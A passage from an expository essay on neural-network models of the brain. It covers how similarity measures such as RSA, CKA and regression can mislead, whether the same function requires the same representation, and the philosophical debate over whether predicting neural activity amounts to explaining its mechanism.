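where T controls how random the choices are. For example, let the similarity be 2 for a horse and a mouse, 1 for the horse and a key, and 0 for the mouse and the key. With T at 1, the model chooses the key 67 percent of the time, the mouse 24 percent and the horse 9 percent. Avitan and Golan set T for each network so that its simulated choices were as variable as those of real people, who agreed with the majority of other participants 67.8 percent of the time.

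They then used each of 20 vision networks in turn to generate artificial judgments, and fitted all 20 to these judgments from scratch. The network that generated the data should have predicted held-out judgments best. With a few thousand judgments, it did so less than 20 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent by chance. The rate was below 50 percent with 100,000 judgments and below 80 percent even with 4.2 million.

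A version of CLIP trained to match images with captions often scored highest even when another network had generated the data. Giving every network the same number of features, 500 principal components, did not help. Networks were harder to identify when the fit had to change their similarities a lot to match human judgments, because other networks could then predict the result more easily.

They were also harder to identify when their fitted features had high effective dimensionality, meaning that many dimensions carried a substantial share of the variance. Researchers commonly calculate this by squaring the total variance and dividing by the sum of each dimension's squared variance. Two dimensions give a value of 2 if they split the variance evenly and 1.22 if they split it 90 to 10. Avitan and Golan note that studies disagree about whether higher effective dimensionality also makes networks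 better at predicting visual cortex.

Restricting the transformation made the right network easier to identify but worsened predictions of the real human judgments. Avitan and Golan see a sharp trade-off between predicting accurately and identifying the right model. Thobani and colleagues had found no such trade-off, but they were mainly distinguishing brain areas or network layers rather than rival models.

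Some flexibility is still justified, because a network could process images much as people do without giving each feature the same importance, and because people differ from one another. Avitan and Golan suggest limiting the transformation according to how individuals vary, as Thobani and colleagues propose, and choosing images on which the models disagree. They caution that their results cannot show how severe the problem is for neural recordings, which provide many continuous measurements per stimulus instead of a single choice. But in real comparisons the true model is not among the candidates, a difficulty their simulations leave out.

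## Whether the same function requires the same representation

Noise, confounds and flexible maps can all distort a similarity score. Even if researchers had none of these problems and could read every activation in two systems exactly, they could not tell from the similarity of the representations alone whether the systems have the same function. Here, a system's function is the output it gives for each input, and its representation is the set of activity patterns that the inputs evoke in a layer on the way to the output. Systems with the same function can represent their inputs differently, and systems that represent their inputs alike can have different functions. However, there is a serious argument that difficult tasks force systems with the same function to represent their inputs alike.

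### Same outputs, different similarities

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied a network simple enough to analyze completely. The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W₁ to produce the hidden activity, and the second multiplies that activity by W₂:

output = W₂W₁x

For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because the two changes cancel, as in the argument for CCA. But the hidden activity changes from W₁x to QW₁x. Unless Q is a rotation or reflection, the similarities between stimuli generally change too.

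The horse, mouse, car and key show how large the change can be. Each stimulus enters the network as two numbers, one for animal (1) or artifact (−1) and one for large (1) or small (−1), and the task is to output both numbers. A network can do this with all its connecting weights set to 1. Network 1 triples the activation of the animal unit and divides it by three in the next layer. Network 2 does the same with the size unit. The table gives the distances between hidden patterns.

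| Pairs of stimuli | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Horse and mouse; car and key | 2 | 6 |
| Horse and car; mouse and key | 6 | 2 |
| Horse and key; mouse and car | 6.32 | 6.32 |

Both networks give the right answer for every stimulus, yet their RDMs correlate at −0.38. Network 1 groups the horse with the mouse, and Network 2 groups it with the car. The two layers would be equivalent under linear regression, because weighted sums of the units in either layer reproduce the other.

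It is even easier to build networks with the same representation and different functions. If we keep Network 1's first layer and change the second so that it outputs only the object's size, every hidden activation stays the same. RSA, CKA and regression would all give the two hidden layers a perfect score, although only one network outputs whether the object is an animal.

Braun and colleagues showed that networks can compute the same function with very different representations. They first used a linear network that had to place items in a hierarchy of categories. They found weights that solved the task perfectly while the items' hidden patterns, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. They then altered a nonlinear network that reads handwritten digits until its activations for 1,024 images looked like a picture of two elephants. The altered network still put every training image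 in the same class as before.

### Small weights and noisy weights

The representation is much less arbitrary if the network must also keep the sum of its squared weights small. Suppose a hidden unit has an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight 1/a, so that its contribution to the output does not depend on a. The squares of these two weights add up to a² + 1/a², which is smallest when a = 1. In the example, the squared weights add up to 4 for the original network and to 9 + 1/9 + 1 + 1, or about 11.1, for each of Networks 1 and 2.

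Braun and colleagues proved that all the solutions with the smallest possible sum of squared weights have the same similarity matrix. The hidden layers of these solutions differ only by a rotation or reflection, and the training data completely determine the matrix. They call such a representation task-specific, and they call a representation task-agnostic if its similarity matrix depends on which of the possible weights the network has.

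Minimizing the hidden activity and the outgoing weights, instead of all the weights, also gives a unique matrix, but usually a different one. Two networks minimized in these different ways can therefore compute the same function and still get an imperfect RSA score.

Braun and colleagues then looked for a practical advantage that would favor task-specific solutions. Performance on new data does not favor them, because it depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same whatever Q is. Resistance to noise in the input also depends only on this product. Noise in the weights is different. Errors in the second layer's weights are multiplied by the hidden activity, and errors in the first layer's weights pass through the second layer. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error grows with

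‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where the columns of X are the stimuli. For the four stimuli, this sum is 8 + 2 = 10 for the original network and 40 + 1.1 = 41.1 for Network 1. The solutions that best resist noise in the weights are task-specific. Since the strength of connections between neurons fluctuates, brains may be under a similar pressure.

To see how this affects the usual measures, Braun and colleagues let the weights drift at random among solutions. RSA scores involving task-agnostic networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. Regression was only slightly better at telling networks with the same function from those with different ones. Its scores depended mainly on how much irrelevant information about the input each network carried. A network that carries a lot of it can predict the others well, but they cannot predict it.

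### Extra units that leave the output alone

Most artificial networks are nonlinear, and there are further ways to change the representation in a wide nonlinear network without changing its function. Many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their summed input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. An engineer can change a layer's activity without changing the network's output by adding a ReLU with outgoing weights of zero, copying a unit and splitting its outgoing weights between the copies, or multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number.

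Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how far such changes can go in networks with one hidden layer. The target can be any similarity matrix, such as one measured in a brain area. If the number of stimuli is at most the number of inputs plus one, as is usual for photographs with thousands of pixels, there is almost always a version of the network whose similarity matrix has a correlation with the target as close to 1 as desired, and another whose correlation is as close to −1 as desired. All versions give exactly the same output for every input.

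For n stimuli, this takes at most n(n − 1)/2 − 1 more units than the smallest equivalent network has. For the 92 photographs that Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed to monkeys and people, the maximum is 4,185 extra units.

The theorem shows that such a network is possible, but ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce one by chance. Theiss and colleagues also found that choosing the smallest weights helps determine the representation here, as it does in linear networks. Under certain conditions, it removes the useless features and gives a unique similarity matrix, however wide the network is. Each remaining feature then counts in proportion to its contribution to the output.

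### A feature that matters but hardly shows

Representations can mislead even when no one has deliberately altered the network. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two unrelated features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were ones. The networks learned to output both perfectly, even for new lists.

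*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) then examines the layer just before the output, where both features have the same role because the network only has to read each of them out. The easy feature explained more than 50 percent of the variance in this layer and the hard feature only about 5 percent. A regression model could therefore explain 90 percent of the layer's variance and miss the hard feature. CKA exaggerates the imbalance, because a direction with ten times the variance counts a hundred times as much.

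The network used its representation of the hard feature to answer questions about it. Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference between the patterns for lists with and without a feature, and added it to or subtracted it from the network's patterns. This reversed the network's answer about that feature for every test item without affecting its answers about the other feature. Reversing the answer took a smaller change for the hard feature than for the easy one, as the hard feature's low variance would suggest.

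RSA gave misleading results for these networks. Networks trained on both the easy and the hard feature looked very similar to networks trained on the easy one alone, and very different from networks trained on the hard one alone. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard features looked more like networks trained only on easy features than like other networks trained on the same hard features.

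Lampinen and colleagues point out that if two people compute something difficult in ways that do not map linearly onto each other, neither person's brain activity will predict that part of the other's well. A model that captures only the easy features they share could then reach the brain-to-brain baseline, matching each person as well as they match each other, and still be unable to do what both of them can do. No one knows how often this happens in real brains. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study of language comprehension by Tuckute and colleagues, in which people shared a few dimensions but most of the explainable variance within each person lay outside those dimensions.

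Part of the imbalance arises because networks learn easy features sooner. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Networks can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which produce different patterns of activity. For example, to determine whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, a network can check that at least one is 1 and that not both are, or it can check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is. Networks may differ in the method they use, and a single network may use several at once.

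The bias toward easy features was common but not universal. In one experiment on pictures of single objects, networks with connections that skip layers represented shape more strongly than color, although color was easier to learn. Small networks trained with one popular combination of methods developed a slight bias toward the hard feature.

### Computing with encrypted numbers

In the experiment with two features, a simple readout could still recover the hard feature. But Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show that a system can compute with information that no simple readout could recover. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do calculations on encrypted data without decrypting them, and the result, once decrypted, is the same as if the computer had worked on the original data.

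Van Dijk and colleagues published a simple encryption scheme in 2010. The key is a secret odd number, and to encrypt a 0 or a 1, a computer adds a small even number and a multiple of the key. With 101 as the key, it could encrypt 1 as 714 (1 + 6 + 7 × 101) or as 3,134 (1 + 2 + 31 × 101), and 0 as 812 (0 + 4 + 8 × 101). Anyone with the key can decrypt a number by dividing it by 101, since the remainder is odd for a 1 and even for a 0.

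Adding the encrypted numbers shows whether an odd number of them stand for 1. The sum of 714 and 812 is 1,526, which leaves an odd remainder, 11, when divided by the key, so exactly one of the two stands for 1. The sum of 714 and 3,134 leaves an even remainder, 10, so either both stand for 1 or neither does. A computer could work out the hard feature this way without decrypting its inputs. But the encrypted numbers aren't grouped by what they stand for, since the 1 stored as 714 is far closer to the 0 stored as 812 than to the 1 stored as 3,134. Real keys are much longer, which makes the pattern harder to find.

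The encryption example shows only that what a system computes isn't always visible in the similarities between its activity patterns. No one suggests that brains encrypt their activity. Lampinen and colleagues note that this kind of computation is too slow for many practical uses, and that a need for speed may be one reason brains and trained networks represent information more simply.

### Changing the score of a trained network

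Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, looked for this freedom in large trained networks. Changing a network's weights slightly alters its outputs sharply in some directions of change, but hardly at all in many others. Their method repeatedly takes a small step in a direction that hardly alters the outputs, then corrects any drift in them. Among these directions, they can choose ones that raise or lower a given score.

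They applied the method to a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, trained to classify photographs, and tried to make its layers as unlike the originals as possible. The weights changed by only 1.3 percent and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But the altered network's CKA similarity to the original was lower than that of any of seven other trained networks, and lower than that of a network with random weights. General damage cannot explain this, because random changes that reduced accuracy by the same amount left CKA above 0.98.

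Huang and colleagues then did the same with Brain-Score's measure of how well a network predicts responses in inferior temporal cortex (IT). Their main test used the top network in the leaderboard's neural ranking. They steered one copy toward a higher score and another toward a lower one. Each copy still made the same decision as the original on at least 94 percent of images. They also steered the smaller transformer and compared the results with the spread across seven architectures.

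| What varies | Range of IT scores |
|---|---|
| Leading network, on the sites and images used for steering | 0.101 (0.618 to 0.719) |
| Leading network, on unseen sites and images | 0.039 |
| Smaller transformer, on held-out images | 0.081 (0.546 to 0.627) |
| Architecture, across seven networks | about 0.075 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that steering one network can change its score as much as switching to another architecture. For the leading network, the range on unseen sites and images was only about half the spread across architectures, which supports a weaker claim. Much of the larger range must have come from fitting the particular recordings. A difference of 0.039 still matters in a close ranking. The overall scores of the more accurate networks in the first Brain-Score ranking covered only about 0.04, although those scores averaged several tests.

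Steering can also make two networks more alike. Huang and colleagues steered the small transformer to resemble a larger one, which raised the mean CKA between the two networks across 13 depths from 0.78 to 0.96. The small network still made the same decisions on 96 percent of the images used for steering and about 90 percent of others. Two separately trained networks can therefore be less alike than their tasks allow. Both CKA values come from the 256 images used for steering, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

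Some of the alterations changed the steps a network used to do the task, not just how it encoded them. In one experiment, a recurrent network had to remember three binary values. The original network stored each of the eight possible combinations as a fixed pattern of activity. One altered version still did the task without fixed patterns. Its activity kept drifting within eight separate regions, mostly in directions that did not affect the output. Other altered versions forgot sooner during long delays or recovered less well when the researchers disturbed their activity, so they had the same function as the original only under the conditions of the original task.

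These networks came from a deliberate search, and ordinary training may rarely produce anything like them. They show that networks can perform the same task with very different representations, but not how much two networks will differ in practice.

### Harder tasks, fewer solutions

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) give a reason to expect similar representations anyway. According to their contravariance principle, the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it, and the more alike any two solutions are likely to be. For example, a network that only has to tell a horse from a key can use either whether the object is an animal or how large it is. If it also has to identify a mouse and a car, it needs both features.

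This would explain why networks trained on demanding tasks come to resemble brains, even though nobody designed them to. Cao and Yamins's principle is also a reason to use hard, natural tasks in experiments. Researchers often simplify a task to make the results easier to interpret, but a simple task allows many solutions, so a model that solves it may work quite differently from the brain.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned the principle into theorems. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns the activity of one into the activity of the other. The layers are strongly aligned if their individual units match one to one, apart from differences in scale. Both definitions apply to a unit's summed input, before its activation function. Their first theorem states conditions under which weak alignment implies strong alignment.

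The argument depends on the activation function. In the RSA example, rotating the patterns by 45 degrees left every distance unchanged, so the original and rotated layers are weakly aligned. The table shows what happens when both layers pass through ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero.

| Stimulus | Original layer, after ReLU | Rotated layer, after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
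| Mouse | (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| Car | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Key | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The rotated layer now has the same activity for the car and the key, so no map of any kind can recover the original layer's activity from it. If two networks are still weakly aligned at the next layer, their units cannot have been rotated relative to each other in this way. More generally, a ReLU puts a bend in the activity where its input crosses zero, and a linear map cannot move that bend.

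The theorem covers only units that the task uses, meaning that their inputs cross zero for some stimuli and the next layer depends on the result. Suppose a task requires at least 800 used units in a layer of 1,000. If two networks solve it and are weakly aligned at this layer and the next, at least 80 percent of this layer's units must match one to one. Yamins and Nayebi treat the number of units a task requires as a measure of its difficulty.

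Their second theorem assumes weak alignment only at the final layer, which networks with the same outputs have automatically. If each layer is also minimal, with no redundant units, then the earlier layers are strongly aligned too, one after another back toward the input. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering, after the pattern that Thobani and colleagues had found in simulated animals. The result can fail for certain exceptional combinations of weights, but weights drawn at random have zero probability of being among them.

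Real networks never match exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also proved an approximate version of the result. It requires that no layer nearly erase a difference between inputs. If one did, two networks could differ greatly before that layer and only slightly at the output. The guarantee weakens with each layer back from the output. If the largest possible mismatch doubled with each layer, it would be 1,024 times as large ten layers back. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated how much the mismatch can grow per layer in real architectures.

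### Which results the theory answers

The theory deals well with networks that differ only in extra, duplicated or rescaled units, because minimality excludes useless and duplicated units and strong alignment ignores rescaling. Regression can also give redundant units little weight. Yamins and Nayebi accept that ordinary RSA and CKA scores can vary greatly between networks whose units correspond. They show how to separate the core of a similarity matrix, which the task determines, from the rest, and they recommend comparing only the cores. This agrees with Theiss and colleagues' finding that removing useless features can give a unique matrix.

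The theorems don't cover the linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied, because those networks have no nonlinear activation function to tie the representation to particular units. But Braun and colleagues' main conclusion is compatible with the theory. Both imply that computing the same function is not enough to ensure the same representation. The networks must also be economical, with small weights in Braun and colleagues' analysis and no redundant units in the theorems.

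The theory helps less with easy and hard features. If its conditions hold, two networks that both compute the hard feature must have matching units for it. But the theorems don't take variance into account, so the matching units may contribute almost nothing to a similarity score. The theorems also show only that a shared task leads to a shared representation. They don't show that two systems with a high similarity score must compute the same thing, which is what researchers infer when they compare a model with a brain.

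It is less clear whether the theory answers Huang and colleagues. Their altered transformer solved a fairly difficult task with nearly the same outputs as the original's, but its representation changed drastically as measured by CKA. Yamins and Nayebi could reply that CKA is sensitive to differences the task does not determine. This reply might also apply to the IT scores. The regression behind them favors directions in which activity varies strongly, and steering may have changed these variances without removing any information. Mapping the altered network's activity back to the original's with a full linear regression would help settle the question.

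The main dispute is whether real networks are close to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi think many networks use a substantial part of each layer, because larger models keep improving when they also get more data and computing power. They speculate that brains are close to minimal too, since unused neurons consume energy. Theiss and colleagues reply that engineers usually make networks larger as tasks get harder, so the number of possible solutions need not shrink.

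Huang and colleagues have some direct evidence from convolutional networks that learned to sort images into different numbers of classes. As contravariance predicts, with more classes, a smaller share of the possible changes to the weights left the outputs nearly unchanged, and even those changes affected the outputs more. But even in the smallest network on the hardest task, a large share of the possible changes still had little effect, and wider networks had even more freedom to change.

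If many solutions remain, the task alone can't explain why trained networks so often resemble one another. Huang and colleagues suggest that training favors a narrow subset of the solutions, and Braun and colleagues cite evidence that common training methods tend to produce small weights. If so, a resemblance between a network and a brain would depend partly on whether learning in the brain has similar biases.

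As a possible test of their account, Yamins and Nayebi predict that, among networks that perform well, regression scores should track similarities in behavior better than RSA or CKA scores do. Bo and colleagues found the opposite, but Yamins and Nayebi point out that Bo and colleagues' collection included many networks with random filters and poor performance, to which the theory does not apply. They also suggest measuring how many units a task requires by narrowing or pruning a network's layers until the network fails at the task.

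## The argument that prediction is not mechanism

Networks with different designs can reach the same predictive score, and networks with the same outputs can differ inside. Critics draw on such findings to argue that a score cannot be an explanation. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To explain a capacity, such as recognizing objects, is to describe the mechanism that produces it.
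2. A model can predict a system's activity without sharing its mechanism.
3. Therefore, success at prediction does not by itself explain the capacity.

### Mapping a model onto a mechanism

The standard source for the claim about explanation is Kaplan and Craver (2011), *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*. They argue that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism, and that otherwise it merely redescribes the phenomenon. Their model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M, is that the model's variables must correspond to identifiable parts, activities and organizational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the parts.

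One of their examples is the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model of moving both hands at once. If you wag your index fingers in parallel, like windshield wipers, and gradually speed up, they will suddenly switch to moving as mirror images. Let φ be the phase difference between the fingers, which is 0 for mirror-image movement and 180 degrees for parallel movement. According to the model, it changes at the rate

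dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

A small deviation ε from 180 degrees changes at the rate (a − 4b)ε, so it shrinks, and parallel movement is stable, as long as b is more than a quarter of a. The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up, and once it drops below a quarter, any small deviation grows until the fingers move as mirror images. The model predicts this switch, but φ describes the fingers, and a and b do not stand for any neuron, muscle or connection, so by Kaplan and Craver's requirement the model describes the coordination without explaining it.

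A descriptive model can become explanatory if researchers discover what its terms correspond to. The difference-of-Gaussians model, which Kaplan and Craver also discuss, represents a visual neuron's response to light as a narrow bell curve of excitation minus a wider one of inhibition. The curves may fit the responses regardless of what produces them, but they would begin to explain the responses if separate groups of cells turned out to supply the excitation and the inhibition.

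In *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, Ross (2015) disputes the thesis that all explanations in neuroscience are mechanistic. Her main case is a type of neuron whose firing rate starts low and rises smoothly as its input increases. Neurons with different ion channels behave this way, and mathematicians can reduce detailed models of all of them to the same simple equation. The equation accounts for the shared behavior by leaving out the details on which the neurons differ.

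A defender of the mapping requirement can reply that the equation explains why many kinds of neuron behave alike, while a description of the channels explains how any one of them fires. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, which Craver co-wrote with Colaço, Poldrack and others, accepts both kinds of explanation. It recommends asking how much explanatory information a model gives about a particular phenomenon, since even the nerve impulse needs several models, each of which covers only part of it. This standard is more permissive than 3M as first stated, and it makes the first premise easier to defend as a claim about explaining how a system works than as a claim about all explanation.

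### Prediction as an aim in itself

Some researchers aim to predict neural activity, not to explain it. Jack Gallant's laboratory identified photographs from brain activity and mapped word meanings across the cortex. In *(Behind The Stage of) Prediction and Topological Models in Neuroscience*, Gessell recalls Gallant telling a group of graduate students at Duke University in 2016: "I don't care about explaining anything. All I care about is predicting."

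The philosopher Gessell has come to think that Gallant had a point. He would choose a model that predicts dementia over one that explains why people get it. He suspects that the usual preference for explanation comes in large part from inertia and will weaken as predictive models find more medical uses.

In *The Predictive Turn in Neuroscience*, Weiskopf (2022) observes that philosophers have worked out the standards for good explanations in much more detail than those for good predictions. He treats predictive models as technological devices that help people make decisions. Whether such a model is adequate depends on the research question and the social setting in which people use it. On this account, a model that predicts which patients will respond to a drug could be adequate for one hospital and inadequate for another with different patients, even though it describes the brain in the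 same way at both.

These positions do not refute the first premise, which concerns what an explanation is and does not require every scientist to look for one. They do limit its use as a criticism, since a model built to forecast dementia can do its job without describing the disease. But this defense is not available for Brain-Score, which is meant to support conclusions about the brain's mechanisms. Even medicine often needs more than a forecast, because a doctor who hopes to prevent dementia has to know what to change.

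Gessell also gives some support to the second premise. He expects that as computing power and data grow, we will have less reason to infer anything about the physical system from a model's predictive success, because the patterns the model finds may not correspond to distinct processes in the brain.

### Understanding from models that are false

In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, the philosopher Chirimuuta (2020) agrees that prediction is not enough but does not think the missing element has to be a mechanism. She compares older, handwritten models of the motor and visual cortex with the artificial networks that now outperform them.

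The population vector algorithm, from 1986, decodes the direction of an intended arm movement from neurons in the motor cortex. It assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and represents the neuron as an arrow in that direction, which is longer the more strongly the neuron fires. The sum of the arrows is the predicted movement. For example, if a neuron that prefers "down" has an arrow of length 3 and one that prefers "left" has an arrow of length 1, the predicted movement is about 18 degrees left of straight down. The algorithm also assumes that firing follows a cosine curve around the preferred direction and that preferred directions are spread evenly. Both assumptions are false, but researchers used this kind of linear decoding for nearly three decades.

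Later decoders use recurrent networks trained to turn neural activity into movement. They let users reach targets faster and more accurately than the best linear method, and they are less affected by day-to-day changes in the neurons. Models of the visual system have changed similarly. Simple models that add up the light in different parts of a neuron's receptive field predict responses to dots and bars but not to natural scenes. Convolutional networks predict the responses of retinal cells to natural scenes fairly well, even when trained only on patterns that look like television static.

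Chirimuuta judges the models by a criterion that the philosopher Henk de Regt took from physics. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. The population vector algorithm meets this criterion, because anyone can see that more firing from the "left" neuron will turn the movement left. The builders of a recurrent decoder cannot give a comparable description of how it relates firing to movement. She concludes that accuracy trades off against understanding. Better tools for analyzing networks would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a trained network's full equation would still have too many nonlinear terms for a person to grasp.

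Neither kind of model meets Kaplan and Craver's requirement, because researchers did not build them to represent the causal process behind the responses. Chirimuuta holds that the simple models of vision still explain something, because they specify a computation and give a reason, such as efficient use of neural signals, why neurons would perform that computation rather than another. In her view, understanding does not require a true model, because people can grasp complex systems only by simplifying and distorting them.

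This is a real challenge to the first premise, but it has a weakness. If a simple model fails on natural scenes, the neuron does not compute the model's function in the conditions for which its visual system evolved. A good reason to compute that function is then, at best, a reason to do something similar to what the neuron does. Chirimuuta can answer that the similarity is often close enough to be useful. A researcher would still need to know where the simple model and the neuron differ, and the more accurate model is the natural place to look.

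### Understanding a model and understanding a brain

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner deny that neuroscientists have to choose between prediction and understanding. They accept that complex models are harder to understand, but point out that neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and a model is only a means to that end. In their example, five factors determine a behavior. Bob's model adds two of them together, and he understands it perfectly. Alice's model weights all five, but she makes mistakes when she uses it and always forgets the last one.

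Suppose the behavior is a weighted sum of five factors, with weights 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the factors have values 10, 20, 30, 10 and 10. The true value of the behavior is 50. Bob predicts 30. Alice swaps the first two weights and leaves out the fifth factor, but still predicts 48. Crook and Kästner conclude that, other things being equal, a partial grasp of a complex and accurate model can give more understanding of the phenomenon than a complete grasp of a simple and inaccurate one.

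The example shows that understanding a model differs from understanding what it represents. It is less persuasive as an answer to Chirimuuta, because it measures Alice's understanding by the accuracy of her predictions, which is the measure in dispute. Alice also starts with a short list of factors and weights, whereas the builder of a deep network has millions of weights and no list of factors. Crook and Kästner treat these as separate difficulties. Training does not produce an explanation, and any explanation researchers extract afterward may be complicated. They think that analysis can often overcome the first difficulty and that the second does not prevent understanding, because an explanation does not have to be simple.

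Their better evidence comes from research practice. Kozachkov and colleagues trained recurrent networks to hold items in memory during a delay. Some had short-term synaptic plasticity, meaning that use briefly changed the strength of their connections, and others did not. Both kinds resisted distraction. When the networks lost connections, performance fell more gradually in those with plasticity, and their activity was also closer to that of the primate prefrontal cortex. By varying one component and comparing the results, the researchers learned something about memory without having to examine the strength of every connection.

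In this case the understanding came from a controlled comparison. Crook and Kästner say that scientists have to combine what they learn from networks with other models and biological evidence. Their argument that prediction and understanding need not conflict is therefore compatible with the conclusion that prediction alone does not explain.

### Accurate models with the wrong mechanism

Ptolemy's astronomical system is the classic case of a model that predicts without sharing a mechanism with what it models. Ptolemy placed the Earth at the center and explained the wandering of the planets by epicycles, circles whose centers move along other circles. Astronomers used his system to predict the planets' positions for more than a thousand years.

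A modern counterpart is an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, described in The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*. They simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits from Newton's laws and trained a transformer on them. The model predicted future positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to output the forces acting on the planets, the results made no sense, and the law of gravity they implied changed with the subset of the data examined. The model had apparently learned different rules that worked for the solar systems in its training data, rather than the single simple law that had generated all the orbits.

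*From Prediction to Understanding* gives the example of Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in many psychology experiments. Centaur predicts the choices of new participants better than classical cognitive models do. Critics found that it sometimes stayed accurate when they withheld the description of the task, which a person would need in order to do the task. Centaur could manage without the description by relying on regularities in the sequence of choices.

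Models that predict neural activity sometimes also contain information relevant to mechanism. A large model trained to predict activity in the mouse visual cortex also contained information about the neurons' types, shapes and connections, which is more than one would expect from mere curve fitting. But a correlation with cell types does not reveal the circuit the cortex uses to compute.

#### Networks that fail psychological experiments

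In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made the best-known case that this problem affects the leading models of vision. They argue that the images in the usual benchmarks differ in many ways at once, so the benchmarks cannot show which features produce a good prediction. Psychologists instead test hypotheses by changing one property at a time, and Bowers and colleagues say that deep networks account for almost none of the results of such experiments.

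One of their examples is networks' reliance on texture over shape. Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which the two conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape about 96 percent of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard network, the figure was 22 percent. Like the texture detector in the RSA example, such a network can still match brain activity that depends on shape, because shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs.

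Bowers and colleagues' article appeared with many replies. James DiCarlo, Dan Yamins and others objected that it offered no alternative model that could take any image and produce a response, and they proposed adding more comparisons with human behavior to Brain-Score. Tal Golan, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and others argued that deep networks are a language for expressing hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis, so when one network fails, researchers can learn from the failure and build another. Felix Wichmann, Simon Kornblith and Robert Geirhos thought that both the hype and the gloom were excessive because networks change quickly. They also thought that a good model should both predict and explain.

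There is evidence that particular networks are at fault. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 on images whose textures they had scrambled, it chose the shape 81 percent of the time. Colaço and colleagues likewise treat texture bias as an objection to specific models of specific phenomena. Crook and Kästner suggest keeping the properties of networks that have biological support, such as units specialized for certain features, and discarding those that lack it, such as excessive reliance on texture.

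These replies support using networks in vision science, but they don't justify inferring a shared mechanism from a high score. If a network can predict the brain well while relying on texture where people rely on shape, the second premise is true of that network, no matter how good later networks are. In their response to the commentaries, Bowers and colleagues agreed that deep networks will have an important role in modeling human vision, but disagreed with many commentators about how to test whether a network and a person see in the same way.

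### When a network counts as a mechanistic model

Cao and Yamins accept the first premise and most of the second. They argue that some deep networks still meet the mapping requirement if researchers choose the right level of abstraction. Their earlier paper, *Explanatory models in neuroscience: Part 1* (2021), sets out a version of the requirement that they call 3M++.

Every mechanistic description leaves things out. No one expects a drug to affect an artificial network as it affects a brain, or a computer chip to respond to a lack of oxygen. A textbook diagram of a synapse does not exactly match any real synapse. Experimenters usually record how often a neuron fires and ignore most of its chemistry. In the standard simplified description, a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, as a unit in an artificial network does. Cao and Yamins argue that if this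 description is too crude for models, it is also too crude for many of the experiments neuroscientists use to test them.

They add two conditions to keep the abstraction from becoming arbitrary. First, the model must be runnable, meaning it can take the same kind of input as the real system, including new examples, and produce the behavior in question. This requires much more detail than a diagram with one box for each visual area, which could not name the object in a photograph. Second, the model must map onto a brain by the same kind of transformation that maps one animal's brain onto another's, the standard that Thobani and colleagues later applied to mice.

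This answers the complaint that artificial networks are too unlike brains to be mechanistic models at all, but it does not fully answer the question of which network has the right mechanism. A runnable model is sure to contain some mechanism sufficient for the behavior, but the brain may use another. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (van Bree, 2023) uses a standard distinction between how a system could possibly work and how it actually works. A circuit that produced the right behavior with different algorithms from the brain's would be only a possible explanation.

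The mapping condition, which is meant to close this gap, tests the match between patterns of activity more directly than the match between causal relations. In experiments by Han and colleagues, some layers of a purely feedforward network looked most like those of a recurrent one, though the two networks cannot both have the causal organization of the same system. Cao and Yamins can appeal to their contravariance principle, which holds that hard tasks leave few solutions, but researchers still dispute how few.

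Colaço and colleagues describe contrary evidence from Sexton and Love, who fed recorded brain activity into a network and observed how well it still categorized objects. Activity from early visual areas supported the network's performance only when the researchers mapped it onto a late layer. If successive layers corresponded to successive visual areas, early activity should have worked in an early layer. The result shows that researchers can test the correspondence between layers and areas separately from the predictive score, though it does not rule out that some network meets the requirement.

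### How much follows from the two premises

If both premises are true, it follows only that prediction is not an explanation by itself. A high score can still be evidence that the model and the brain share a mechanism. This evidence is weaker the more often models with the wrong mechanism score just as well.

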